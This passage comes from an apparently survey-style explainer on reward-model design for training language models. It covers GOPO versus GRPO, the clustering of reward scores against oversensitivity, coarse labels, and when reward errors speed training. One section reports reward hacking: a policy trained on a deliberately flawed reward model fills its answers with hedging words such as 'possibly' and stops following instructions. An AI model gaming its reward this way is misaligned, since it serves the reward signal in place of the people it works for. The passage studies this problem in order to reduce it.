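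The team trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GOPO and GRPO to summarise, chat and follow instructions. On the first two tasks, GPT-5 compared responses from the two methods after the same number of training steps. GOPO won 46% to 62% of the time, usually just over half. It reached GRPO's best reward on new prompts in about half as many steps.

Part of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight responses per prompt, GOPO's values are spread about 1.3 times as widely as GRPO's. This has the same effect as weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model, and GOPO's policies did drift faster. Comparing the methods at equal distances from the original model, as in the experiments on transformed rewards, would have shown how much of the gain came from using ranks.

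### Rounding the reward model's scores

Ranks always separate responses, even equally good ones. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of false distinction oversensitivity and consider it a serious problem. In one example, a leading reward model, Skywork V1, scored answers to a request for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, though both answers are correct. Jack Sock, who didn't win, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

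Discriminative ability is the probability that a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, and specificity is the probability that it gives two equally good responses the same score, within a small tolerance. A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and still be oversensitive. Suppose every correct answer scores between 0.6 and 1.4 and every incorrect one between −0.4 and 0.4. Correct answers always score higher than incorrect ones, but the policy can still raise its reward by switching from one correct answer to another. Replacing all scores above 0.5 with 1 and the rest with 0 removes that incentive and still separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

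In practice nobody knows where the cut-off belongs, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate it from the reward model's uncertainty. They score each response four times using dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units, and measure how much the score varies. From this they calculate the probability that two responses' scores differ by less than a set amount. Responses go into the same cluster only if every pair in it has a high enough probability. The clusters then get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order.

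For Skywork, two responses could share a cluster only if there was at least an 80% probability that their scores, allowing for noise, were within 10 of each other. If two scores are 6 apart and each varies with a standard deviation of 3, the probability is 83%, so the responses can share a cluster. If the scores are 8 apart, the probability falls to 68%, which is too low. The extra scoring made training about 15% slower.

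On a test with several correct answers per prompt, clustering raised the specificity of a reward model called GRM from 41% to 79% and lowered its discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. A developer who relied on the test's usual accuracy measure would have rejected clustering, because accuracy fell from 83% to 35%. It fell because the measure requires every good response to outscore every bad one and counts a tie as a failure.

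To see whether clustering limits reward hacking, the team built reward models with a known flaw. Most of the training pairs favoured responses that followed the instructions, but 10 or 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". With the raw scores, the policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. In the 20% case, it answered a riddle with a string of sentences full of "possibly". With clustered scores, it hedged much less and kept following instructions.

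The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on four existing reward models and two penalty strengths, with three runs each. The tests were IFEval, which checks precise instructions such as length limits, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and in none was it significantly worse. These were the average scores on MATH with the stronger penalty, where the original model scored 47.2:

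| Reward model | Raw scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The largest gain came from preventing collapse, since policies trained on ArmoRM's raw scores became much worse than the original model. The Skywork V2 result counts as no significant change only because one of its three runs failed, which made the results vary enormously. The 24 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from eight training set-ups tested three times each, but ten clear gains and no clear losses are still unlikely to be luck.

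Clustering and GOPO treat small score gaps in opposite ways, yet both did better than ordinary GRPO. If eight responses are equally good, GOPO spreads them from −2 to 2, while clustering ideally gives them all the same reward, which leaves the policy unchanged. Both may have worked because their tasks differed. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, so small gaps between correct answers mean little, whereas a small gap between two summaries may reflect a slight difference in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues' theory assumes that responses fall into groups of equal quality, which is less plausible for stories or advice.

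### Rounding scores is different from rounding labels

Rounding a reward model's scores and collecting coarse labels have different effects, so these results don't show that coarse ratings are good for training. Suppose raters can answer only "good" or "bad", with a threshold at 0 and noise of $\sigma=0.5$. With enough of these labels, a reward model learns scores of 0.50, 0.66 and 0.84 for outputs of quality 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The scores are fine-grained even though the labels have only two values, because the noise acts as dither. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 with a cutoff of 0.6 would produce rewards of 0, 1 and 1, so the two better outputs would get the same reward.

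Developers round scores after the reward model has combined evidence from thousands of ratings, and they can undo the rounding or move the cut-off. Coarse grades in the labels remove information before training. When one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses the same grade, no later processing could recover the differences among them. Ordinal regression, as Afsharrad and colleagues use it, combines graded labels with a continuous score, so it doesn't round the reward.

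Rounding scores can also make a spacing error worse. On the uneven scale, the wrong guess scores 1.84, the cautious answer 2.25 and the right guess 3.50. If each gets its own cluster, the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and guessing averages 2, the same as the cautious answer. If the wrong guess and the cautious answer share a cluster, both get 1 and the right guess gets 2, so guessing averages 1.5 and beats the cautious answer.

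### Errors that speed up training

All the methods so far assume that the ideal reward for training is the true one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that this isn't always so. They study policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact calculations. If outputs share no features, training changes the log-probability of output $y$, up to a constant shared by all outputs, at the rate

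$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward.

Two kinds of error are mostly harmless according to this formula. If an output's reward is below the policy's average, training makes that output less likely whether the reward is slightly or vastly too low. If the policy almost never produces an output, a wrong reward for it has little effect. The familiar harmful error is a high reward for a bad output.

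A mediocre output can also slow training when its reward is correct. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so training pushes the policy about 18 times as strongly toward the mediocre output as toward the best one. The policy settles on the mediocre output and may take a very long time to leave it. If the mediocre output wrongly gets a reward of −1, training makes it less likely and the policy moves straight to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output starts out rare enough.

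If a reward model gives a mediocre reward to a bad but common output, the policy can get stuck producing that output, even though the best output still has a higher reward. A reward model that ranks all outputs correctly could therefore train a policy slowly just because of how it spaces the rewards.

The uneven scale, which scores the middle output too low, could therefore speed up training if the policy can learn to produce the best output instead. But in the example of the ambiguous question, the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to guess right, so a low reward for the cautious answer only encourages guessing.

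The team tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both. In some other cases with one easy constraint, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the constraints were equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

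They also used the theory to refine accuracy as a measure of reward model quality. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if the worse responses score below the policy's average. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, this version usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

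### What the spacing costs when optimisation is gentle

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a formula that can put a price on spacing errors. They consider a policy that moves a small Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$ from the original model by giving more weight to high-scoring outputs. The improvement in true quality is approximately

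$$\sqrt{2d}\;\rho\,\sigma_u + B\,d$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of quality, $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, and $B$ is a correction that depends on the shape of both distributions. An affine transformation of the scores leaves this gain unchanged. Other monotone transformations can change both $\rho$ and $B$.

For small $d$, the first term dominates, so the proportional loss from uneven spacing is about $1-\rho$. With three equally common outputs of quality −1, 0 and 1, the uneven scale gives a correlation of 0.947, a loss of about 5%. The milder thresholds, which are as uneven as those of Kaiser and Lepinteur's typical respondent, give 0.994, a loss of about half a percent. A reward model with perfect spacing but random errors half as large as the spread in quality would give a loss of about 11%.

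The team checked the formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories by reweighting existing texts, but only up to a divergence of 0.10. Even best-of-2 selection usually corresponds to a divergence of about 0.19, and some of the policies trained on raw and transformed rewards reached about 14. The reward model's errors at the top of its scale can matter far more at such distances than near the original model.

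Choi, Nam and Lee also trained a model with DPO, stopping within the range they had checked. As measured by a second reward model, its gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have produced at the same divergence. That shortfall is much larger than the loss from the more uneven of the two scales.
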